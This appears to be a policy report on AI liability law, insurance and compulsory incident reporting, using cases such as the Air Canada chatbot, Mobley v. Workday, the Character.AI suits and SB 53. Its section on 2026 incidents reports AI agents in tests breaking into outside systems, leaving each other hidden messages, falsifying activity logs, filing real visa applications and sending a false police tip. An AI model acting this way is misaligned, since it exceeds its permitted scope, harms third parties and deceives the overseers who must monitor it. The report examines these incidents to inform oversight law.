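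The choice between strict liability and negligence affects spending when some victims never sue. Suppose the lender expects to bear half the harm from unfair refusals. Under strict liability, it spends $230,000 on testing. Under negligence, suppose courts treat $300,000 of testing as reasonable care. A lender that meets this standard owes no damages, so its total cost is about $305,000, including a small remaining loss of profit. If it falls short, its lowest expected cost is $330,000, made up of $230,000 for testing and $100,000 in losses. It therefore spends the $300,000.

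That advantage disappears if too few victims sue. Once the lender's share falls below about 39%, ignoring the standard and paying the occasional claim costs less than meeting it. Negligence also requires a court to decide what reasonable care is, which is hard for a new technology. And a lender that meets the standard has no legal reason to consider using AI for fewer decisions.

### When liability works worse than regulation

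The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison of liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argues that which works better depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability has the advantage when companies understand their risks better than officials do. It can also be cheap to run, since courts act only after someone brings a claim.

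Regulation works better than liability when victims won't sue or the company can't pay. Victims may not sue because the harm is spread across so many people that no single claim is worth a lawyer's time, or because they can't prove what caused it. Both problems affect the lender's wrongly refused applicants, who lose $1,500 each.

A company also spends too little on prevention when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause, a problem Shavell (1986) analysed formally in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose a smaller lender with $1 million in assets runs the same $10 million risk, and every applicant would sue and win. It can lose at most $1 million, so its expected loss is $200,000 and it spends $69,000 on prevention instead of $300,000. Shavell (2005) adds that such firms take up risky activities too often because they don't face the full expected cost.

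Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, show that insolvency and missing lawsuits need to be treated separately. Missing lawsuits reduce a company's liability proportionally, while insolvency caps it. Larger awards can correct for missing lawsuits, but they have no effect on a company that already stands to lose everything it has. The cap also removes the incentive to make a disaster smaller. The small lender would save nothing by checking its refusals every month, even if that halved the harm to $5 million, because it would lose its $1 million either way. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also dispute the common view that negligence handles both problems better, and find it superior only under some conditions.

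### Air Canada's chatbot

In a small Canadian case, a tribunal readily held a deployer liable for its chatbot's error. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested applying for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It awarded about C$650 in damages, or C$812 with interest and fees.

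Air Canada's defence would have weakened liability for every deployer if it had succeeded. According to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability regarding misinformation* (2024), the tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the idea. The tribunal held the airline liable even though, as the law firm Lerners notes, the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, which Moffatt hadn't read.

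None of Shavell's obstacles applied. The customer had the chatbot's words in writing, the loss was easy to calculate, the airline could pay, and the tribunal was cheap to use. Even so, most people would not bring a claim over a few hundred dollars, and a small-claims decision does not bind other courts. An airline that looked only at the award would have little reason to improve its chatbot. It might still do so to help customers trust the answers, but it had that incentive before the case.

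### Workday and the rejected job applicants

*Mobley v. Workday* is closer to the refused loan. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued Workday for discrimination in 2023 after more than 100 employers that used its hiring software had turned him down. In 2024 the judge allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday, the provider, acted as an agent of the employers, who are the deployers. If courts accept that theory, a provider could owe damages to people who never bought anything from it. After almost four years, no court has decided whether the software discriminated.

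In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective action against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and to refuse a wider class action over race, sex, age and disability. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

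The main obstacle to liability is proving cause. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a news report on the court filings, describes the company's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says that each employer decides whether to switch the features on, and that recruiters make the decisions. Workday further argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

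That last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most job applications end in rejection or silence, with or without AI. It would be more useful to compare how often each happened to older and younger applicants, but the plaintiffs' expert could not do so because the data Workday handed over did not include age.

How much Workday could lose will probably depend on whether the applicants can sue together. Workday's motion, if granted, would split the collective action into individual suits (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Few applicants suing alone could afford to hire experts to examine the software.

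Some legislators have tried to remove obstacles to such claims. Mills reports that since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have not been able to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, but an applicant must still discover that she has a claim.

### Suits over users' deaths

Unlike a dispersed harm, a death causes one family an enormous loss that they know about, and a lawyer may take the case for a share of the damages. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn her son into a sexual and romantic relationship and encouraged his suicide.

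In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case. The judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. A trial might have clarified how far those rulings reach, but the two companies settled with the family in January 2026 (杨, 2026, *Character.AI 再遭指控被指输出有害建议*). The settlement left other courts free to disagree with the judge.

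The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for negligence and product liability. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to sources of help. In December 2025 the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of the son who killed her. That case tests whether a chatbot's provider can be liable to victims who were not in the conversation.

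Cause is hard to prove in all these cases, because a suicide or killing usually has several causes and the chatbot may have been one of them. The companies changed their products anyway. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raine suit, and in late 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Journalists, legislators and regulators were also pressing both companies at the time, so the lawsuits weren't the only reason for the changes, but they helped start that pressure. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says several states began investigating Character.AI after the Florida suit.

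### Character.AI and the firm that cannot pay

Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company's accounts suggest that the operational problems were the largest, and it would probably have run out of money even if nobody had sued it. It spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, but its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). By August 2026 it was losing $8–9 million a month.

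The bankruptcy still shows how much people with claims for damages against such a company could recover. At an auction in December, an investment firm's new subsidiary, Smirks and Pangs, won the chatbot platform with a bid worth more than $32 million. Disney won a licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, puts the cash part of the Smirks and Pangs bid at $24.7 million. The two deals would bring in about $44.7 million in cash, roughly what the company had recently been losing every five months. The company must pay the costs of the bankruptcy and any creditors with priority before ordinary claims for damages.

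A future claim of $50 million and one of $500 million would have had nearly the same effect on Character.AI's finances, because its shareholders could lose only what they had invested. Much of the company's value had also been paid out before the first suit over a death. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for its 2024 licence, and most of that went to buy out investors. Families who sued both companies could recover money from Google only if they showed that it shared responsibility. Google says it did not help develop Character.AI's products.

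A bankruptcy sale can separate a business from its old liabilities. The company asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Old claims would then normally attach to the money from the sale, and the buyer would be liable for harm it causes after the sale. This helps creditors, because buyers pay more for a business without lawsuits attached. But it also lets a later owner earn money from the product without paying for harm that occurred before the sale.

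A coalition of state attorneys general also pointed out that the limits on children's use were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions the states had asked for. After 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale, the parties agreed that the buyer will not receive any under-18 accounts or their data, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale still needs approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December 2026.

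Shavell examined two ways of dealing with firms like this. A minimum asset requirement keeps out companies that couldn't pay for the harm they might cause, but it also excludes some small firms whose products would do more good than harm. Compulsory insurance guarantees money for victims without excluding those small firms, but it makes firms more careful only if the insurer can see how careful they are.

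### What court discovery reveals

In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. State investigators have similar powers. Internal emails, test results and customer records obtained this way can show what a company knew about a risk, when it knew and what it did next, whereas a survey relies on a manager's answer about whether the company mitigates the risk.

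In October 2026, Kentucky filed its complaint against Character.AI without the earlier redactions. It alleges that chatbots urged some users to hurt, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). 杨 adds that the state cites a March 2025 message to the company's support desk, in which a user complained that a chatbot had told them to jump off a bridge. If that is right, the company had received a direct warning.

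The attorneys general also used company records to measure the product's reach. They count more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). A company can say in a survey that it mitigates risks to children without giving such a number.

Evidence from lawsuits has limits. A complaint contains the worst examples one side could find and doesn't show how common they were. Courts often keep documents secret, and a case may settle before any become public. Discovery also can't produce information a company never collected, such as the applicants' ages in the Workday case.

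Discovery can discourage a company from learning about harm. If a lender tests its system for bias and finds some, lawyers for applicants who sue can ask for the results, while a lender that never tests has nothing to hand over. US courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, but that rule doesn't cover test results. A court could remove the advantage of not testing by treating the failure to test as negligence, or by presuming fault when a company has no records.

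### Contracts between provider and deployer

The company that a court orders to pay doesn't always bear the loss. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal losses, and a liability cap limits what one party to a contract can claim from the other.

If the lender and provider were both rich, well informed and able to bargain freely, it would hardly matter which of them the applicants sued, because the lender would pay the provider to correct the model whenever that was the cheapest way to avoid damages. But software companies commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. If the lender pays $100,000 a year for the system and owes applicants $4.5 million in compensation, it can recover about 2% of that from the provider, the only party able to retrain the model.

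A right to sue the provider directly helps most when the deployer is small. A small lender that can't pay $4.5 million won't bargain for protection against a liability of that size, so the provider faces no pressure from its customer. This is one argument for letting job applicants sue Workday as well as the employers.

Providers have offered customers more protection on copyright. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all promised to defend business customers against claims that output from the providers' models infringes copyright, if the customers meet certain conditions. These promises do not cover a loan applicant's claim of discrimination. One reason is that a provider can influence copyright risk through its training data and filters, while discrimination also depends on how the deployer uses the system. Publishers and film studios are also much more likely to sue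 than refused applicants, so business customers had more reason to demand protection against copyright claims.

### EU liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Each member state has to turn it into national law. A victim must show that the product was defective, that they suffered a loss and that the defect caused the loss, but does not have to prove negligence.

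Two provisions help victims who can't see inside an AI system. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. It can't use a contract to escape its liability to the victim. A deployer that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer.

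The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses are not enough on their own for a claim. The refused applicant could use the directive against the manufacturer of an AI-controlled heater that burned down her house, but not against the lender or the software company over the loan.

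A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have come closer to helping her. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, which would include most credit scoring. In some cases, they could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

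The applicant still has other legal options. National laws forbid discrimination, and the GDPR allows compensation for harm from unlawful use of personal data. EU law also lets approved consumer organisations bring some claims on behalf of many people. These options may make the lender cover some of her loss, but without the special presumptions she would often have to prove how a system she can't inspect came to refuse her.

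### How insurers price or exclude AI losses

An insurer sets a premium by estimating what it will have to pay in claims and adding a margin for its costs and for uncertainty. It can use decades of claims to estimate losses from car accidents, but it has few AI claims to study, and a model may change several times during a one-year policy. Many AI losses could also occur at once. A faulty update to a popular model could harm the customers of thousands of companies on the same day, whereas a fire in one shop seldom causes a fire in another city.

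Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, which applies to any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professional firms. Many older policies don't mention AI, which leaves companies and insurers to argue after a loss about whether it is covered.

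Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the company Armilla, that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has AI agents audited against a safety standard and also offers insurance.

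Whether insurance leads to more mitigation depends on how the premium responds to a company's precautions. Suppose the lender would bear half the harm from unfair refusals, and so spends $230,000 on preventing them. If it then buys a policy that covers all damages at a fixed price, it bears only its own lost profit, so its spending falls to zero. If the insurer can measure the lender's precautions and reduces the premium by the full saving in expected damages, spending returns to $230,000. If the insurer passes on half the saving, the lender spends $170,000.

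Older kinds of insurance have increased harm in some cases and reduced it in others. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that when US states made car insurance compulsory, fewer people drove uninsured but more people died on the roads. In US workers' compensation, by contrast, a large employer's premium depends on its own accident record. Michael Moore and W. Kip Viscusi estimated that workplace deaths would be as much as a third higher without workers' compensation.

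AI insurance policies that require testing give companies a reason to test, at least for the faults the insurer checks. A small deployer that buys a general policy may get no discount for its precautions, because measuring them would cost the insurer more than the policy earns. There is little public evidence yet of how much premiums fall when companies make their AI systems safer.

An insurance exclusion makes a wealthy company more careful, because the company must pay its own damages. A company without enough assets to cover the damages gains no such incentive, and its victims lose the insurer that might have paid them.

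### Does liability favour the risks that are easiest to sue over?

Critics object that liability directs money towards whatever lawyers can take to court. In 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a copyright class action over pirated copies it had collected for its models. The authors could identify their books, and US law sets minimum damages for each infringed work, so they didn't have to prove what they had lost. The refused applicant, who has lost $1,500, has neither of these advantages.

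The objection is stronger if a company's safety budget is fixed. In the spending model, the lender decides on each risk separately, so a new threat of lawsuits increases spending on one risk without reducing it on the others. But a real lender may have one team of five people. If the lawyers ask that team to spend a year checking the training data for copyrighted text, it will have less time to test for unfair loan refusals.

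Companies may also spend money on protection from lawsuits instead of safety. For example, a chatbot provider can add a long disclaimer, and a lender can keep better records of its decisions without improving them. Liability that is too strong may also lead a company to withdraw a useful service, because the company pays for the harm its product does but collects only part of the benefit. A chatbot provider that fears lawsuits over suicide might end every conversation about despair, including those that help.

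One reply is that the neglected risks had very little funding to begin with, so shifting some money towards risks with real victims may still be an improvement. Lawsuits over deaths made companies act on a severe harm that user satisfaction scores would not have revealed. Legislators can also change which harms are easy to sue over. Minimum damages, class actions and presumptions of fault could make it easier for refused applicants to sue, as copyright law did for authors. Each would also bring more weak claims, and companies would pay to settle some of them.

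Public enforcement can fill part of the remaining gap. A state can sue without being the injured party, as Kentucky did with Character.AI, and it can seek changes to a product as well as money. But officials also choose their cases, and they may prefer those that voters will understand. New York State auditors found in December 2025 that New York City was not effectively enforcing its law on bias audits for hiring software, even though it can fine employers up to $1,500 a day for each violation.

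Liability does little about harms to society as a whole, which companies hardly ever mention to investors. When AI-made propaganda misleads voters, for example, nobody can claim damages, so increasing them won't help. The Turkish news outlets that lost traffic from Google are an intermediate case. Their losses were measurable, but a change to search rankings is not usually a legal wrong. Someone would first have to decide that their losses should count, and courts usually leave that value judgment to legislators.

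## What compulsory incident reporting reveals and whether it changes behaviour

A reporting law makes a company disclose an incident even if no victim has a claim or knows that anything happened, whereas court discovery produces a company's records only after somebody has sued. The EU and several US states have passed such reporting laws for AI, and a series of events in 2026 tested them.

### The parts of a reporting duty

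*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) breaks the design of a reporting system into seven choices: its goal, who sends and receives reports, which kinds of incident count, whether harm must already have happened, how the state enforces the duty to report, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. Legislators also have to set a deadline for reporting and decide whether to publish the reports.

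One weak choice in the design of a reporting law can make the others ineffective. Suppose a law required the imaginary lender to report any pattern of unfair refusals within 15 days of discovering it. A lender that never compares its refusals by district will never discover a pattern, so the 15 days never begin. If the lender does report one but the agency only files the report, the applicants gain nothing.

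The table compares five reporting duties. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the definitions and most of the deadlines. The terms for vehicle crashes are those that applied from June 2025.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who learns of it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office | In force |
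| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems such as credit scoring | A "serious incident" | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities | Deferred to December 2027 or later |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A state emergency office; the legislature and governor get a yearly summary | In force |
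| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Same definition as California | 72 hours | State authorities | Starts in early 2027 |
| US crash-reporting order | Makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance | A crash soon after the system was in use | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for some lesser ones | The federal road safety agency, which publishes most of the data | Began in 2021, narrowed in June 2025 |

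A frontier developer is a provider that trains AI models with more computing power than a legal threshold, which only a few companies exceed. The EU's term "serious incident" covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law.

California's definition is narrower. Three of its four triggers require actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

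Illinois has also copied the definition, in a law that likewise takes effect in early 2027, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Three states will then apply almost the same test, so any gap in California's wording will also be in the other two states' laws.

### What an ordinary deployer has to report

The lender trains no frontier models, so none of the three state laws applies to it, but it does have older duties. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that all 50 US states require companies to notify people after certain breaches of personal data. A listed company must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Neither duty covers 200 wrong refusals, because nobody stole any data and investors lost almost nothing.

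A few industries have their own incident reporting rules. Companies that run driverless taxis must report crashes, and US hospitals must report deaths that a medical device may have caused, including devices that use AI. These rules, or close predecessors, existed before the recent interest in AI. No similar rule covers landlords that screen tenants with AI or employers that use it to rank job applicants.

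The EU's rules for high-risk systems will reach further once they apply. Unlawful discrimination in credit scoring breaches laws that protect fundamental rights, so the software company would have to report it. A lender that found such discrimination would have to tell the software company and the authorities. But as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, the report goes to the authorities and not to the public. The refused applicant might never hear of it.

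One reason to start compulsory reporting with frontier developers is that a single faulty model can affect thousands of deployers at once. Another is that a small lender may have nobody who could write a technical report. The expert panel that rated AI risks by severity put dangerous capabilities at the top, and the state laws follow that order much more closely than companies' own lists do. But the laws leave out the harms that most often affect applicants, patients and workers.

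CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes three reporting channels. Companies would have to report a defined set of incidents and could volunteer others, and members of the public could also file reports. California has a version of the third channel, in which its emergency office accepts reports from anyone. The office must review developers' reports but "may" review the public's, according to the text of the law reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack.

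### The Hugging Face breach

In June and July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test, according to KQED, a public broadcaster.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that a deputy director of California's emergency office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been hurt, which ruled out three of the four triggers. It is less clear whether the breach met the fourth, which covers deception of the developer. The agents had left each other hidden messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, which looks like such deception. The law makes an exception for tests of deception, but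 this test was for hacking ability, so the exception arguably did not apply. Whether a report was required would then depend on whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, and it has an obvious interest in finding that the episode did not.

The emergency office defended the threshold by saying that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier, stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach.

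OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In September the governor ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). California also enacted a framework for independent organisations to audit AI systems, and compulsory child-safety audits for companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Audits can find faults before they hurt anyone, but they are not a way to notify the state of a recent breach. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still described the definition of a critical safety incident as narrow.

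OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, but whether it had to is disputed. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta consider the duty unclear, because the breach caused no death, no disruption of critical infrastructure and arguably no serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

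The AI Office judged the notification insufficient and opened an investigation. California, which has a more precise definition, received no report and so had nothing to question. A vague reporting duty can work better than a precise one if companies expect the regulator to interpret it broadly, though it leaves honest companies less sure what the law requires.

### Late notice in Australia and Philadelphia

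An OpenAI agent also breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age reported in November 2026 that the breach happened in June and that the Australian government learned of it in September. Fischer and Presta add that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before writing to a general public inbox. The company apologised and said it should have shared its early findings instead of finishing its internal investigation first.

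In October Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken several unintended actions during testing. One model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October.

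California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI stayed silent for a month after discovering its breach, so it would have missed that deadline if the breach had been reportable. Anthropic might well have met it, because nearly all of its delay came in the two months before it noticed the false tip. Only better monitoring, not a shorter deadline such as New York's 72 hours, would have shortened those two months.

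Fischer and Presta judged that none of these events clearly met the reporting threshold in the state laws. Most exposed no personal data, so breach-notification laws did not apply. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, concludes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from outside researchers, government evaluators, the companies that were breached and the AI firms' own announcements. Google, for instance, disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, nearly two months later.

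The record so far is therefore stronger evidence against the thresholds than against reporting itself. It is also incomplete, because California keeps reports confidential and a company could have filed one about another event without the public knowing. The state's first annual summary is due from 1 January 2027.

### The White House's demand for disclosure

After Anthropic's announcement, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. Hoefer reports that a few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for doing so. The next day NIST and two federal security agencies published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

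Those practices are voluntary, and no federal law clearly requires AI companies to report such events. A company that ignored the demand would risk its relations with the government, which may matter a great deal if it sells to the government or needs its approval. But the demand carries no fine, and a later administration could drop it.

The federal practices define the triggering event quite differently from the state laws. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place, whether or not outsiders are harmed. The visa applications look like a control incident even though nobody was hurt. They would not count if an attacker had tricked the model into filing them, because someone would then have directed the action. The practices also cover near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable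 or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Under the practices, companies should keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system.

This definition would have caught most of the events of 2026. It would still miss the lender, because it covers only AI that disobeys its operator, and a screening system that refuses reliable applicants from one part of town is doing what its operator set it up to do. The choice of what triggers a report therefore partly determines whose losses count, and national security officials and AI developers have had more say in this choice than borrowers.

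### What happened when other companies had to disclose

The AI reporting laws are too new for anyone to have measured whether they change behaviour. Older disclosure rules provide better evidence, and some of it is encouraging.

Since 2010, US law has required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. The government already published the same records on a website, so the law added no new information but changed who was likely to read it. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners do not file with the SEC, before and after the change. Injuries at the companies' mines fell by 13% and safety citations by 11% relative to the other mines. Companies report their own injuries and could have hidden some, but government inspectors issue the citations, so the fall was probably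 real. Output per worker also fell, which suggests that the mines gave up some production for safety.

Stock prices and mutual fund holdings suggest that investors were one reason for the change, which makes the study relevant to AI companies with shareholders. But mines already have a complete official record that inspectors help to compile, and an injured miner knows that the mine injured him. Nobody keeps such a record of unfair refusals. A law that only required companies to disclose their AI incidents in annual reports would therefore reveal only the incidents they had chosen to notice.

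In 2013 Britain began requiring listed companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The harm from these emissions falls almost entirely on people outside the company. Saeri and colleagues cite a study by Downar and co-authors (2021), which found that the companies then cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies. The study used official emissions records, from before and after the rule, for industrial sites in the EU's carbon trading scheme. It also found no significant change in the companies' gross profit margins.

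This is the most encouraging result for harms to society as a whole, since no individual could have sued over the emissions. However, damage to public information has no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, which is the same at every company. Companies in the trading scheme also paid for their emissions, so cutting them saved money. Britain introduced an extra carbon charge on power generation in the same year, so the comparison has to separate the effect of that charge from the effect of reporting.

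The third case concerns AI directly, although no law was involved. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They tested the systems on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament in Africa and Europe and named the companies. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year and added two companies. The table shows error rates for women with darker skin.

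| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions with much lower error rates, while the two newcomers had error rates about as high as the first three had originally. This suggests that being named made a difference. The evidence is weaker than the mine study's, because only five companies were tested and nobody had tested the newcomers earlier. The first three also knew which photographs the auditors used and could have improved mainly on photographs like those. The auditors' role carries over best, since they measured a fault that the companies had not disclosed and that the people affected could not have measured themselves.

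Laws that require companies to notify people of data breaches come closest to incident reporting. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared US states that adopted these laws in different years and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. Part of the benefit may come from victims freezing their credit or watching their accounts once they know. An applicant who learned that a faulty AI system had rejected her could apply again, but none of the new state AI laws requires a developer to tell the person harmed.

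In each of these cases, the information reached people who could act on it, such as investors, customers or victims. A confidential report to a state office can change behaviour only through the officials who receive it, so these studies give little reason to expect the same effect.

### Companies that avoid finding out

A reporting duty, like court discovery, can make a company worse off for having looked for problems. In the spending model, the lender would lose $800,000 in business if its unfair refusals became public. With a 10% chance of exposure, it spends about $15,000 a year on prevention, and its total expected cost, including the losses it still bears, is about $115,000. Suppose a new law requires the lender to publish any pattern of unfair refusals it finds, and a cheap monthly check would certainly find one, but too late to reduce the harm. If the lender runs the check, exposure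 is certain, so it spends $96,000 on prevention and its total expected cost rises to $196,000.

The check would benefit everyone else, because the extra prevention cuts total expected harm from about $1.7 million to about $770,000. But the lender saves $81,000 a year by not checking, so the law will fail unless it also requires monitoring and makes skipping the monitoring cost the lender more than that.

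Even companies that monitor carefully miss some problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. Harm spread thinly over many people may never appear in a provider's data. For such cases, Sidhu and colleagues see no substitute for reports from those affected.

Companies also leave things out of their reports on purpose. In October 2023 a driverless taxi owned by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path, then dragged her along the road. Cruise's crash reports to the federal road safety agency omitted the dragging. The company later paid the agency $1.5 million, and another $500,000 over a criminal charge of filing a false report. The reporting order did not make Cruise disclose the dragging, but it made the omission an offence, which the authorities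 could prove because there was a victim and a video of the crash.

California's law has fewer such checks. It protects whistleblowers who disclose serious dangers, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). They may be the most likely source of information about an incident that harms no one outside the company. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for some of SB 53's stricter duties, that is 0.2% of revenue.

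### Too many reports, and too careful ones

Heavier fines create the opposite problem, over-reporting. US banks must report suspicious transactions, and they face penalties for missing one but hardly any for reporting too many. Banks and other businesses with the same duty, such as casinos and securities firms, filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year. The economist Előd Takáts modelled this system and found that very high fines make banks report so much that the authorities can no longer pick out the useful cases.

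AI incident reporting could also produce more reports than officials can read if near misses became reportable, since large developers' monitors already raise more alerts than people can easily review. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists sorting incident information among the main decisions facing California. It would help if companies reported deaths and break-ins individually and quickly, and near misses in a batch every few months. Urgent reports would then be few enough for officials to read, and the batches could show which safeguards repeatedly almost fail.

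Companies can also report defensively, with statements that are true but uninformative. Research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' cybersecurity warnings once helped predict which companies would be breached. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began including such warnings regardless of their actual exposure, and the warnings became less predictive.

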